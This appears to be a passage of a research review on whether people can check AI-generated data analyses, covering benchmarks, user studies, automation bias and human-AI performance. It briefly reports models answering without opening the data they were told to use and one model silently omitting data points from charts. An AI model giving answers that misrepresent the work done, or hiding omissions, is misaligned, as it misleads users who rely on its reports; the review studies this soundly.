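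DABstep, another well-known benchmark, is no longer a useful measure of current systems. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) puts credible results on its hard questions at around 20 to 26 percent, but the entries it names use older models. It also reports recovering the answers to 59 of the hard questions from public sources. Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* has stopped accepting requests to validate results, and a second version is coming.

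Results can depend heavily on the choice of model. With the same tools and instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 81 percent on KramaBench and the older GPT-5.5 scored 22 percent. Across all five benchmarks in the study, GPT-5.5 answered 54 percent of the tasks without opening the data, although it was instructed to compute its answers from the data. Models were right 7 percent of the time when they answered without opening the data, compared with 44 percent when they opened it. A manager who reads only the final text might not be able to tell whether the model opened the data.

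Some benchmark failures would do the manager little harm. *DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 136 wrong answers from Grok 4.5, which had the best score on the paper's test in mid-2026, at 66 percent. In 60 of these, the model found the needed result but added or left out columns in the table it submitted. She could ignore an extra column. In another 31, the model misunderstood the request, which is more serious.

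Sourati and colleagues found that once models had looked at the data, they rarely got the arithmetic wrong. Their most common errors were selecting the wrong part of the data and misreading a document. A benchmark can count a selection as wrong because somebody has decided beforehand which part of the data is right. Nobody has done this for the manager, whose answer can depend on whether the system compares last quarter with the spring or with the year before.

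## Whether users can check the system's analysis

The sales manager has to notice for herself when an analysis contains a mistake or depends on a debatable choice. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested people much like her and found that they often missed serious flaws, including some that took no technical knowledge to spot.

The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at least once a month to make decisions. None had worked as a programmer or data scientist. Each reviewed eight analyses of the same data, which covered 27 weeks of sales and marketing at an invented television company. Each analysis addressed a broad task, such as explaining sudden peaks in sales or estimating how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. An AI model wrote and ran code for the task, then described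 its methods and results in plain language. Participants saw only the description, which the researchers had edited where necessary to match the code.

Every analysis had at least one flaw that the researchers knew about, and they encouraged participants to look for it. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words. The three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. A manager reading a report between meetings has much less encouragement to look for flaws.

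Even so, participants found no flaw consistently. Only one person noticed many of the flaws, and all ten people missed some of those that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision. In one task, the AI looked for the mix of prices, promotions and advertising that would maximize sales, but considered only values within the range of past data. This ruled out spending more on advertising than ever before, which is an obvious idea for a marketer, yet nobody pointed this out.

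About 72 percent of the flaws participants found involved technical content, but they tended to discuss the methods in general terms without testing the details. In another task, the AI compared two forecasting models and reported that the better one had a mean squared error (the average of the squared forecasting errors) of about 134 million. A typical error was therefore roughly the square root of that, or 11,600, which is hard to judge without knowing the company's normal weekly sales. The AI had also tested the models on only a fifth of the 27 weeks of data, or five or six weeks. A marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in the method. A chief marketing officer objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A real estate manager criticized the split between training and test data, but wanted more data for testing than for training, which would have made the models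 worse.

### Mistakes and omissions

Half of the participants noticed the flaw in the pricing analysis. The task was to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. A reader could see this by comparing the request with the answer, since both were on the page.

Most participants missed the flaw in the analysis of sales peaks, which took no account of holidays. They surely knew that holidays affect sales, but the AI's answer contained no wrong statement about holidays that might have reminded them. To notice the gap, they had to stop reading, think of the usual causes of a peak, and check whether the AI had considered each one. Virk and Liu found the same pattern elsewhere. People flagged faulty logic more often than missing elements, and when the AI had to create new variables for predicting sales, nobody named one it should have added.

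Someone who does an analysis by hand has to think of possible causes and may remember holidays while doing so. Someone who reads the system's analysis starts with the causes the system selected, which in the sales manager's case means the competitor's price.

### Steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu suspected that people overlooked the AI's decisions because they were hard to find in paragraphs of text, or because readers couldn't think of anything the AI might have done instead. They recruited 18 more people for a second survey and had the AI write new answers to the same eight tasks. Each person reviewed four answers that set out the AI's method in separate steps, and four that also listed two alternatives to each step. For example, where the AI had used the mean squared error, one alternative was to average the size of the errors without squaring them.

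Eight of the nine people who saw the pricing analysis in steps noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Of nine others who saw alternatives as well as steps, only four noticed. With groups this small, a gap as large as either of these would turn up about one time in seven even if the layout made no difference. The AI had also rewritten its answers between the two surveys, so the layout wasn't the only thing that changed. The step layout made a substantial difference only for this flaw, which was already fairly obvious.

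The alternatives had mixed effects. On three tasks, including the pricing one, people found more flaws without them. The alternatives for these tasks were technical and the actual flaws were simpler, so the extra text may have distracted people from the flaws. On four other tasks, including the analysis of sales peaks, people with alternatives found the most flaws by a wide margin, but those flaws weren't directly related to the alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may have made people think harder about the whole analysis. This would be useful, because an alternative to an existing step can't directly reveal a missing one.

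Some participants recognized when an alternative was better than what the AI had done, and others didn't. Neither their professional experience nor the time they spent on a task explained the difference.

The model that wrote the analyses, Llama 3.1 70B, is now old. Current models probably make fewer crude errors like testing a single price, so the results are weak evidence of how often a manager will encounter a flaw. They are better evidence about readers, who haven't changed as quickly. If the flaws that remain in newer systems' analyses are mostly omissions and debatable choices, they will be the kind participants found hardest to see.

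### Reviewers who know more

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals with experience in data analysis check answers from an early version of ChatGPT's data analysis tool. Unlike the marketers, these analysts could see the code, the original data and the tables the AI produced along the way. Eight of the ten answers in the study were wrong, and the analysts made 52 checks, 39 of them on wrong answers.

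In 41 of the checks, the analysts began by following the AI's procedure. They often turned to the data once something looked wrong, and they could find omissions there that weren't visible in the text. For example, when asked for the five top-rated Nivea products in a shop's records, the AI missed the products listed under a separate brand, "Nivea Men". One analyst discovered this by looking through the tables. Other doubts came from general knowledge. An analyst noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another thought 2,800 flights in a day seemed like a lot.

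Following the procedure closely could also mislead people. One question asked how many items bought in November had been returned. The person asking wanted the number of different products, but the AI had counted units. An analyst looked at the original data, used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, and approved the result because it matched. The analyst had in effect checked the AI's answer against the AI's own interpretation of the question.

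Analysts who didn't know Python could often follow the system's Python code because they knew the same operations from SQL or spreadsheets. One analyst translated each step into equivalent SQL. The sales manager doesn't know these operations from another tool, so for her the code would add little to the explanation.

Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, studied people who knew their data much better. Ten scientists who study how cells are arranged in tissue each spent about an hour analysing their own images with Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis. The tool's tasks included drawing cell boundaries and removing background signal.

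All ten scientists checked the work by looking at the images. They also agreed that an explanation and code would not be enough for them to trust a result they couldn't see. They used their own knowledge to decide what to look for and how to interpret it. One scientist accepted the agent's warning about a faulty signal because they remembered that the antibody for it had run out. Another corrected the order of the image channels after looking at a preview.

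The tissue images were a good check because they existed before the agent did anything, but getting them into a usable form took effort. One scientist wanted to examine cell boundaries in a familiar image viewer and got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. Eight of the ten scientists also had trouble following what the agent was doing while it worked. For the sales manager, a comparable check might be a retailer's stock count, which her system can't show her.

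Expertise can also lead people to explain away a wrong result. One scientist saw unusually large cells in the agent's output and attributed them to the tissue, saying "these are just big cells", but the agent had chosen a method that didn't suit the tissue. A manager who knows her region well could explain away a strange figure in the same way.

Scientists who inspected results more closely tended to expect less help from such tools (rank correlation −0.83). Close inspection may have lowered their expectations, or low expectations may have led them to inspect more closely. Because the ten scientists worked on different data, the correlation could also reflect differences in their tasks. Hugie and colleagues did not assess whether the scientists' judgments were correct, so the study gives a good picture of what experts look at but not of how many errors they catch.

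### Checking in ordinary use

The marketers and the analysts looked for errors because researchers had asked them to. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave no such instruction to 20 people without training in data analysis or design, who used ChatGPT to make charts from data on films or cars. One task was to show a film investor which genres tend to do better. Participants tried to verify the data or the calculations three times in total across 60 sessions.

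The researchers judged 42 of the 178 charts to be unusable or barely usable. ChatGPT identified none of these as a problem, although it often suggested an optional improvement. Participants wrote down 11 false conclusions, ten of them from charts with design problems. None of the 11 came from ChatGPT's text, so participants had misread the charts. On average, participants still rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9. Several said they trusted ChatGPT because its charts looked clear.

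Two participants asked ChatGPT about trends in film budgets and revenues and got charts of nearly the same design that showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one participant and added them up for the other. Each chart would look fine to someone who hadn't seen the other. For example, if 10 films earn $50 million each in one year and 20 films earn $40 million each in the next, the average falls by a fifth while the total rises from $500 million to $800 million.

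Taking more control over chart design didn't reliably help. In some sessions, participants specified a chart's design or questioned ChatGPT's output, and in others they left the design decisions to ChatGPT. Charts from both kinds of session had similar numbers of design flaws, but all the unusable charts came from sessions in which participants took more control. Some participants had asked for designs that couldn't work, such as a different color for each of 700 items, and ChatGPT often didn't warn them.

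Lee and colleagues also gave the opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither produced an unusable chart, and both made fewer design errors. But Claude sometimes left out data points without disclosing it. This is worse for a novice than a cluttered chart, because a chart with missing points can look clean.

People say they check AI output far more often than these participants actually did. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 percent said they checked AI output at least sometimes. People may exaggerate how careful they are, and the survey also covered every kind of AI use. A quarter of those who answered said they compared the output with other sources, such as search engines or websites. Users can check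 the date of a battle this way, but not an explanation of why one company's western sales fell.

Some people (11 percent) said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people may not check when the only errors are hard to spot. For example, an analysis of sales peaks that ignores holidays doesn't look suspicious. People's reasons for not checking included that the task was unimportant, that they had come to trust AI, and that checking would use up the time AI was meant to save.

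Respondents disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes. They preferred reminders to check the results, and some wanted to know how. The marketers' experience supports these preferences, since they saw a warning on every task that there were errors but received no method for finding them.

### Explanations that persuade

Explanations might help users check an AI's answer, because a reader who can see the reasons for it can judge whether they are good. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people on three tasks: deciding whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions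 right.

One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was a set of highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer, and for logic questions it was a short written argument. On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time without AI, 89 percent with the AI's answer and confidence level, and 88 percent when they also saw an explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

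On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. They were therefore more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these two effects roughly cancelled out in this average.

The way the researchers prepared the logic questions suggests why. Their source book explained only the right answers, so they wrote an equally concise argument for each wrong one, in the same tone. If someone can write a plausible argument for every option, a plausible argument is weak evidence that an answer is right. A language model could similarly write one fluent paragraph that gives the competitor's price as the cause and another that gives full warehouses.

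On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone answered correctly on the reviews the AI got wrong, so its errors may have been easy to recognize. Participants may also have learned to rely on the AI less because they found out after every review whether their answer was correct, feedback the manager rarely gets.

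Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for a second answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they weren't more accurate overall, perhaps because they could doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one. On the reviews, people rated explanations written by a person as more useful than the AI's, but did no better with them.

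The researchers conclude that explanations should inform people instead of just convincing them. They cite a medical model whose explanation showed that it treated a history of asthma as *lowering* the risk of dying from pneumonia, so medical experts could see that something was wrong. That explanation described how the model worked in general, while the highlighted words only supported one answer at a time. The review and logic tasks are much simpler than a business analysis, and the AI was an old text classifier, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

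### Links from claims to computations

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that analyses clickstreams, which are records of what visitors do on a website. The chatbot stores each result in a table with the steps that produced it. It links each figure in its answer to the matching entry, so a user who points at the figure sees the steps recorded during the analysis.

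In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3 percent of South African mobile users abandon their purchase between the cart and the checkout. A reader can't tell what this is a percentage of. The linked steps show that 67.3 percent of all South African mobile visits reached the cart and 36 percent reached the checkout, and that 31.3 is the difference, so it is a share of all these visits. Of the visits that reached the cart, about 47 percent did not reach the checkout (31.3 ÷ 67.3). Which figure the chatbot is reporting might matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to redesign the checkout page.

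Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, all with jobs related to data analysis. Participants read ten statements about an online shop and rated how accurate each seemed, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the statements, a third also saw the program code and its printed output, and a third saw the linked steps. Every statement was correct in the first experiment, but in the second the researchers put errors into four of the ten.

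| Average rating | Statement only | Code | Linked steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, correct statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, correct statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements evidently couldn't tell correct ones from wrong ones, since they rated the wrong ones slightly higher. People who saw linked steps distinguished the two very clearly. The linked steps were not detectably better than code for correct statements.

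The design makes the seemingly impressive result for wrong statements hard to interpret. Only in the group with linked steps did the interface mark each wrong claim in red and highlight the conflicting figure or step. These participants mainly had to believe a fact-checking tool that had already found the errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can find an error by reading the linked steps themselves, which would need a test without the red marks.

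The group with code had to find the errors without help, and their average rating for wrong statements was close to zero. Two of the four errors were misreadings. In one, the program calculated that the United States had 1,844 times as many visits as Colombia, but the statement gave the ratio as over 2,000. A reader could catch this by comparing the two numbers, without understanding any code. In the other two, the program left out a filter. One statement gave the share of traffic from email among people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation included every age. A reader had to notice the missing step to catch this. The average covers both kinds of error, so it doesn't show whether the omissions were harder to spot.

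Law and colleagues caution that they measured how accurate the statements seemed to people, not whether anyone made better decisions. The steps were also already open on the screen, whereas in ordinary use people have to point at a figure to see them, and the people who made charts with ChatGPT seldom checked anything.

Links like these could still help the sales manager if she used them. The steps would show which earlier quarter the system had compared with the latest one, and she could ask for a different comparison. The steps would contain nothing about the retailers' warehouses, because the system never looked at those.

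## Trust and the acceptance of wrong answers

The sales manager can't check most of her system's analysis, but she still has to decide whether to act on it. Pham and colleagues argue that people in her position decide based on trust. If she does, she will decide well only if she trusts the system when it is right and doubts it when it is wrong.

### A survey of trust in Vietnam

Between January and March 2025, Pham and colleagues surveyed 250 business professionals in Vietnam, recruited mainly through LinkedIn and professional networks in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City. They excluded anyone who wrote database queries, built dashboards or modelled data, and anyone who didn't regularly use dashboards or reports to make decisions. Respondents used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) to rate statements about how reliable they found AI-generated insights, how willing they were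 to rely on AI analytics in future, and how good their own decisions were.

The researchers combined the ratings into a score for each topic and estimated path coefficients between the scores. A path coefficient measures how strongly one score goes with another, in standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance between one person's score and the average). The coefficient from trust to perceived decision quality was 0.31. If two people are equally willing to rely on the system in future but one trusts it one standard deviation more, the model predicts that the more trusting one will rate her own decisions 0.31 standard deviations higher.

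Trust was also indirectly linked to how people rated their decisions. People with more trust were more willing to rely on the system (0.34), and people who were more willing rated their decisions higher (0.36). Multiplying these gives an indirect link of about 0.12, and adding the direct link brings the total to about 0.43.

These links are fairly strong, but they connect opinions with other opinions. The survey could give the same coefficients at a company whose system is right 90 percent of the time and at one whose system is right 40 percent of the time, because at both, the people who trust the system most might also be the happiest with their decisions.

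Pham and colleagues assumed that trust affects decision quality, but people answered all the questions at once, so the scores could look much the same if managers came to trust their systems after making decisions that turned out well. Other factors could also raise both scores. The researchers suggest organisational culture, management support, industry and thinking style, and they did not control for education or earlier experience with AI. The self-rating biases they warn about could also inflate the link. The screening questions covered dashboards and reports but not AI, so some people may have rated their trust in systems they had hardly used.

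Pham and colleagues think it plausible that explanations gave users "calibrated" trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability. Their survey can't show this, because it measured how much people trusted their systems but not how often the systems were right. It also combined explanations, plain-language questions and automatic insights into a single score. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations often made people more willing to accept the system's answers, whether right or wrong.

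### Following and rejecting

Trust is an attitude to a system, whereas reliance is what a person does with its output. A manager might distrust her company's system and follow it anyway because her boss expects her to. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and argue that measures of trust don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. That depends on which of four things happens with each output:

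| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The manager rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

How often a user follows an AI system is a poor measure of how well she tells its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the system is right on 80 of 100 questions and she follows it on 80. She might have accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one. But if she chose at random which 80 answers to accept, she would on average accept 16 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 16 of the 80 right ones.

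The table has its own weakness, because she may agree with an answer she would have given anyway. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures that account for the person's answer before she sees the AI's, and ten of the 22 studies use this approach. Relative AI reliance measures how often she switches to the AI's answer when she starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance measures how often she keeps her answer when she starts out right and the AI is wrong. If she switches in 15 of 20 cases of the first kind and keeps her answer in 4 of 10 of the second, she scores 75 percent and 40 percent. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100 percent on the first measure and zero on the second.

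These measures suit tasks that people can answer on their own, but the sales manager may have no first answer, or only a hunch, to compare with the system's. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, so there is less evidence about people making decisions in their own jobs.

The table and the measures also depend on hindsight. If a system is nearly always right and nothing about an answer looks suspicious, following it can be reasonable even when it turns out to be wrong. A single case of over-reliance therefore doesn't show that someone reasoned badly.

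### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without looking for evidence against it, predates chatbots. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in people using software that supports medical decisions. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. The sales manager would make one if she cut the price on the system's advice even though a retailer had told her that his warehouse was full. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt her to. The sales manager would make one if she never asked about warehouses because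 the system hadn't mentioned them.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed automation bias and the related problem of complacency to how people allocate their attention. A person with several tasks may give less attention to the one that a machine seems to be handling.

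Experts also accept wrong answers from AI. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

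Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The group offered advice without deliberate errors scored 84.9 percent on average, while the group offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. Both experiments compare wrong advice with better advice, so neither shows how much wrong advice harms doctors' performance compared with no advice.

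*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) makes that comparison more directly, by recording what pathologists thought before they saw the AI's advice. They judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent. They switched to the AI's answer in only 67 of 560 assessments. In 38 of these (7 percent of all assessments), they gave up a right judgment for a wrong one, and in the other 29 they corrected a wrong judgment. The 7 percent understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

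### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term cognitive surrender for a general tendency to stop deliberating and accept an AI's answer. They argue that automation bias, which refers to particular errors, is too narrow a term for what people do with chatbots. They don't think surrender is always irrational, since a system may be better than the person at the task.

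Three experiments tested the idea with 1,372 people, including a small additional online sample. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants had a chatbot based on GPT-4o beside each puzzle and could choose whether to use it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short, confident explanation each time.

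In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was right (a gain of about 25 points) and 31.5 percent when it was wrong (a loss of about 14 points, or 15 in the paper's summary). They used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they used it, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

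The 80 percent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers on their own. People opened the chatbot on 53 percent of the puzzles it would get wrong. If it had no effect on the rest, the whole 14-point loss came from that 53 percent, so the loss on those puzzles was about 27 points (14.3 ÷ 0.528). For every 100 of those puzzles, people adopted about 80 wrong answers from the chatbot, but they would have got about 53 wrong without it. The chatbot therefore caused about 27 more wrong answers per 100 puzzles, which is still a lot.

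For the same reason, the experiments measure surrender only indirectly. Across all three, people who consulted a wrong chatbot followed its answer in 73.2 percent of cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7 percent, people rejected its answer and found the right one, which they count as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 percent, people rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. However, the surrender figure would include someone who thought hard and made the same mistake as the chatbot, and would leave out someone who copied a right answer without thinking.

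People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 percent on average against 65.3 percent for people working alone. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because the chatbot was right on about half of the puzzles and people who had it solved about 51 percent overall, roughly five points more than people without it. But their confidence was nearly 12 points higher, and it wasn't detectably lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

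People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds by about 3.5. If these people had filled in the Vietnamese survey, they might have rated their decisions highly too.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 percent under this limit. Among time-limited participants who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy was 71.3 percent when the chatbot was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. When it was right, these participants did much better than people who had no time limit and no chatbot. Time pressure didn't reliably change how well people distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

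In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who consulted the chatbot, the rewards and feedback raised the share of its wrong answers they rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The table shows how many puzzles people solved.

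| Group | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Money and feedback helped people resist the chatbot's wrong answers, but they helped even more when people did a puzzle without the chatbot. The gap in accuracy between working without the chatbot and working with one that was wrong grew from about 12 points to about 19, because people who tried harder got more answers right on their own.

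The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because participants got both or neither. The manager already has a financial reason to be right, but nobody tells her immediately whether the competitor's price caused the fall in sales.

### When following pays

Using the rounded figures from the first experiment, it is possible to estimate how accurate a chatbot has to be before having it raises accuracy. If it is right with probability *p*, the expected change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

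25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15.

This is positive when *p* is above 15/40, or 37.5 percent (36 percent with unrounded figures). So a chatbot that was wrong more often than right could still have helped on average, mainly because people solved fewer than half of the puzzles alone.

The break-even point depends on how well people do without help. In the third experiment, it was about 31 percent for people given neither money nor feedback and about 53 percent for those given both. These two figures are less certain because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. All these estimates also assume that people would react the same way to a more or less accurate chatbot. They would probably follow a more accurate one more readily, which would increase both the gain when it was right and the loss when it was wrong.

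Accuracy scores also weight all mistakes equally. Suppose the manager's system is right 80 percent of the time and affects her as the chatbot affected people in the first experiment. Over 100 questions, its right answers give her 20 extra right answers (80 × 0.25) and its wrong answers lose her 3 (20 × 0.15), so her accuracy rises by 17 points. Now suppose each extra right answer saves $1,000, but each mistake the system causes is a price cut that costs $10,000. She gains $20,000 and loses $30,000, so she loses money overall even though she is right more often. The system would have to be right about 86 percent of the time for her to break even. A survey of how she felt about her decisions might not reveal the loss.

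### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A manager who can't tell why sales fell can admit it and phone retailers before changing prices. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people almost stopped admitting they didn't know when they had an AI to consult. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer.

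In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent with it. Across the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, people were right 27.5 percent of the time without AI and 9.2 percent with it. Confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it in the one experiment that measured it. People hardly ever declined to answer, even when the advice appeared without their asking for it.

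Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Declining cost nothing, so answering paid off on average only when they were more than 50 percent sure. In the experiment that repeated this rule before every question, people without AI answered 27 percent of questions correctly and declined 41 percent, losing about half a cent per question. People with AI answered 16 percent correctly and declined only 8 percent, losing about 6 cents per question. When money was at stake, people with AI consulted it less and were right slightly more often, but not nearly often enough to offset their wrong answers.

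Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI in these experiments can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was unreliable. But participants didn't know that, and someone whose chatbot is usually right about films might reasonably expect this one to be right too. The experiments clearly show that people don't notice when they have moved from questions an AI can answer to ones it can't, but they don't show whether people would still stop saying "I don't know" after seeing the AI fail several times.

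An analytics system could have the same effect on the manager. It might produce a fluent explanation for the fall in sales even if its data can't show the cause, and she might then no longer see "we don't know yet" as an answer she could give.

### Recruiters and the better AI

If people pay less attention to a system that is usually right, a more accurate system could in theory lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua presents a simple model of this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter can either follow an AI's recommendation or do the work herself, which takes effort but guarantees the right decision. Suppose the effort is worth it to her only if the AI has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. She does the work herself if the AI is right 75 percent of the time, so her decisions are always right. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, she follows it and is right 85 percent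 of the time. Both choices are reasonable for her, but her employer gets better decisions with the less accurate AI.

Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their CVs. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their skills, so there was a right answer for each. Some recruiters had no AI. Each of the others had an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always, and knew how accurate it was.

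Recruiters with the 85 percent AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75 percent AI and were more likely to follow its recommendations. They were also less accurate on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in accuracy on the decisions alone was too small to be clear. Recruiters with either AI did better than those with none, and the advantage of the 75 percent AI came mainly from experienced recruiters.

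In a blog post about the study, Jason Collins (2024) estimated from the published results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3 percent of the time with no AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the better one. Recruiters would have scored about 85 percent by always following the better AI, so they must have rejected its correct recommendations on at least one application in ten.

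"Falling asleep" is therefore a misleading description of what went wrong. The recruiters put in less effort, but their worst problem was relying too little on the AI. Collins also points out that the instructions described the better AI more warmly, so the wording could have affected the recruiters as well as the stated accuracy. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. That seems right, and it makes the study decent evidence that people work less hard alongside a better AI, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions.

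### Trust that changes with use

The Vietnamese survey treats trust as something a person has a certain amount of, and most of the experiments lasted a single session. *Distributed Cognition and Human-AI Delegation in Knowledge Work* (S.G. and Lyytinen, 2025) instead draws on ongoing observation of radiologists who use AI diagnostic tools. It finds that trust in the AI's claims is a "dynamically negotiated practice", meaning that radiologists keep working out how far to trust the AI as they use it, and that trust is neither a given nor a precondition for delegating. On this account, trust helps people calibrate their judgment and protects them against both automation bias and unwarranted aversion to AI.

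This describes trust at work more realistically than a single rating from 1 to 5. It may also explain why experts sometimes resist wrong advice, as the pathologists mostly did. But observing radiologists can't show how often they accept a wrong finding. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also gained experience with the system, because ten correct suggestions in a row early on gave them a reason to trust it before it misled them.

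Radiologists can also look at the scan themselves, so they can compare the AI's finding with their own each time. The manager could check the system's answers to simple questions, for example by asking it how many orders a retailer placed in May and confirming the number with the retailer. If the system got 20 such questions right, she would have good reason to trust its order counts, but she would still know very little about whether to trust its explanation of why the orders fell.

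## Whether people with AI decide better than either alone

Even if the sales manager sometimes follows a wrong answer, she may decide better with her system than without it, and she may still decide worse than the system would alone. Researchers can test either comparison, and the results can be very different. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which doctors had a median score of 74 percent on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it.

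Researchers call an improvement over the person alone augmentation, whereas synergy requires beating the AI as well.

Researchers pool experiments that measure different things by converting each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If unaided people average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.5 means that people with AI average 75.

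### Two reviews of the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier paper. The table gives the pooled values of *g*.

| | 2024 review | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
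| --- | --- | --- |
| Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 (370 results) | 0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

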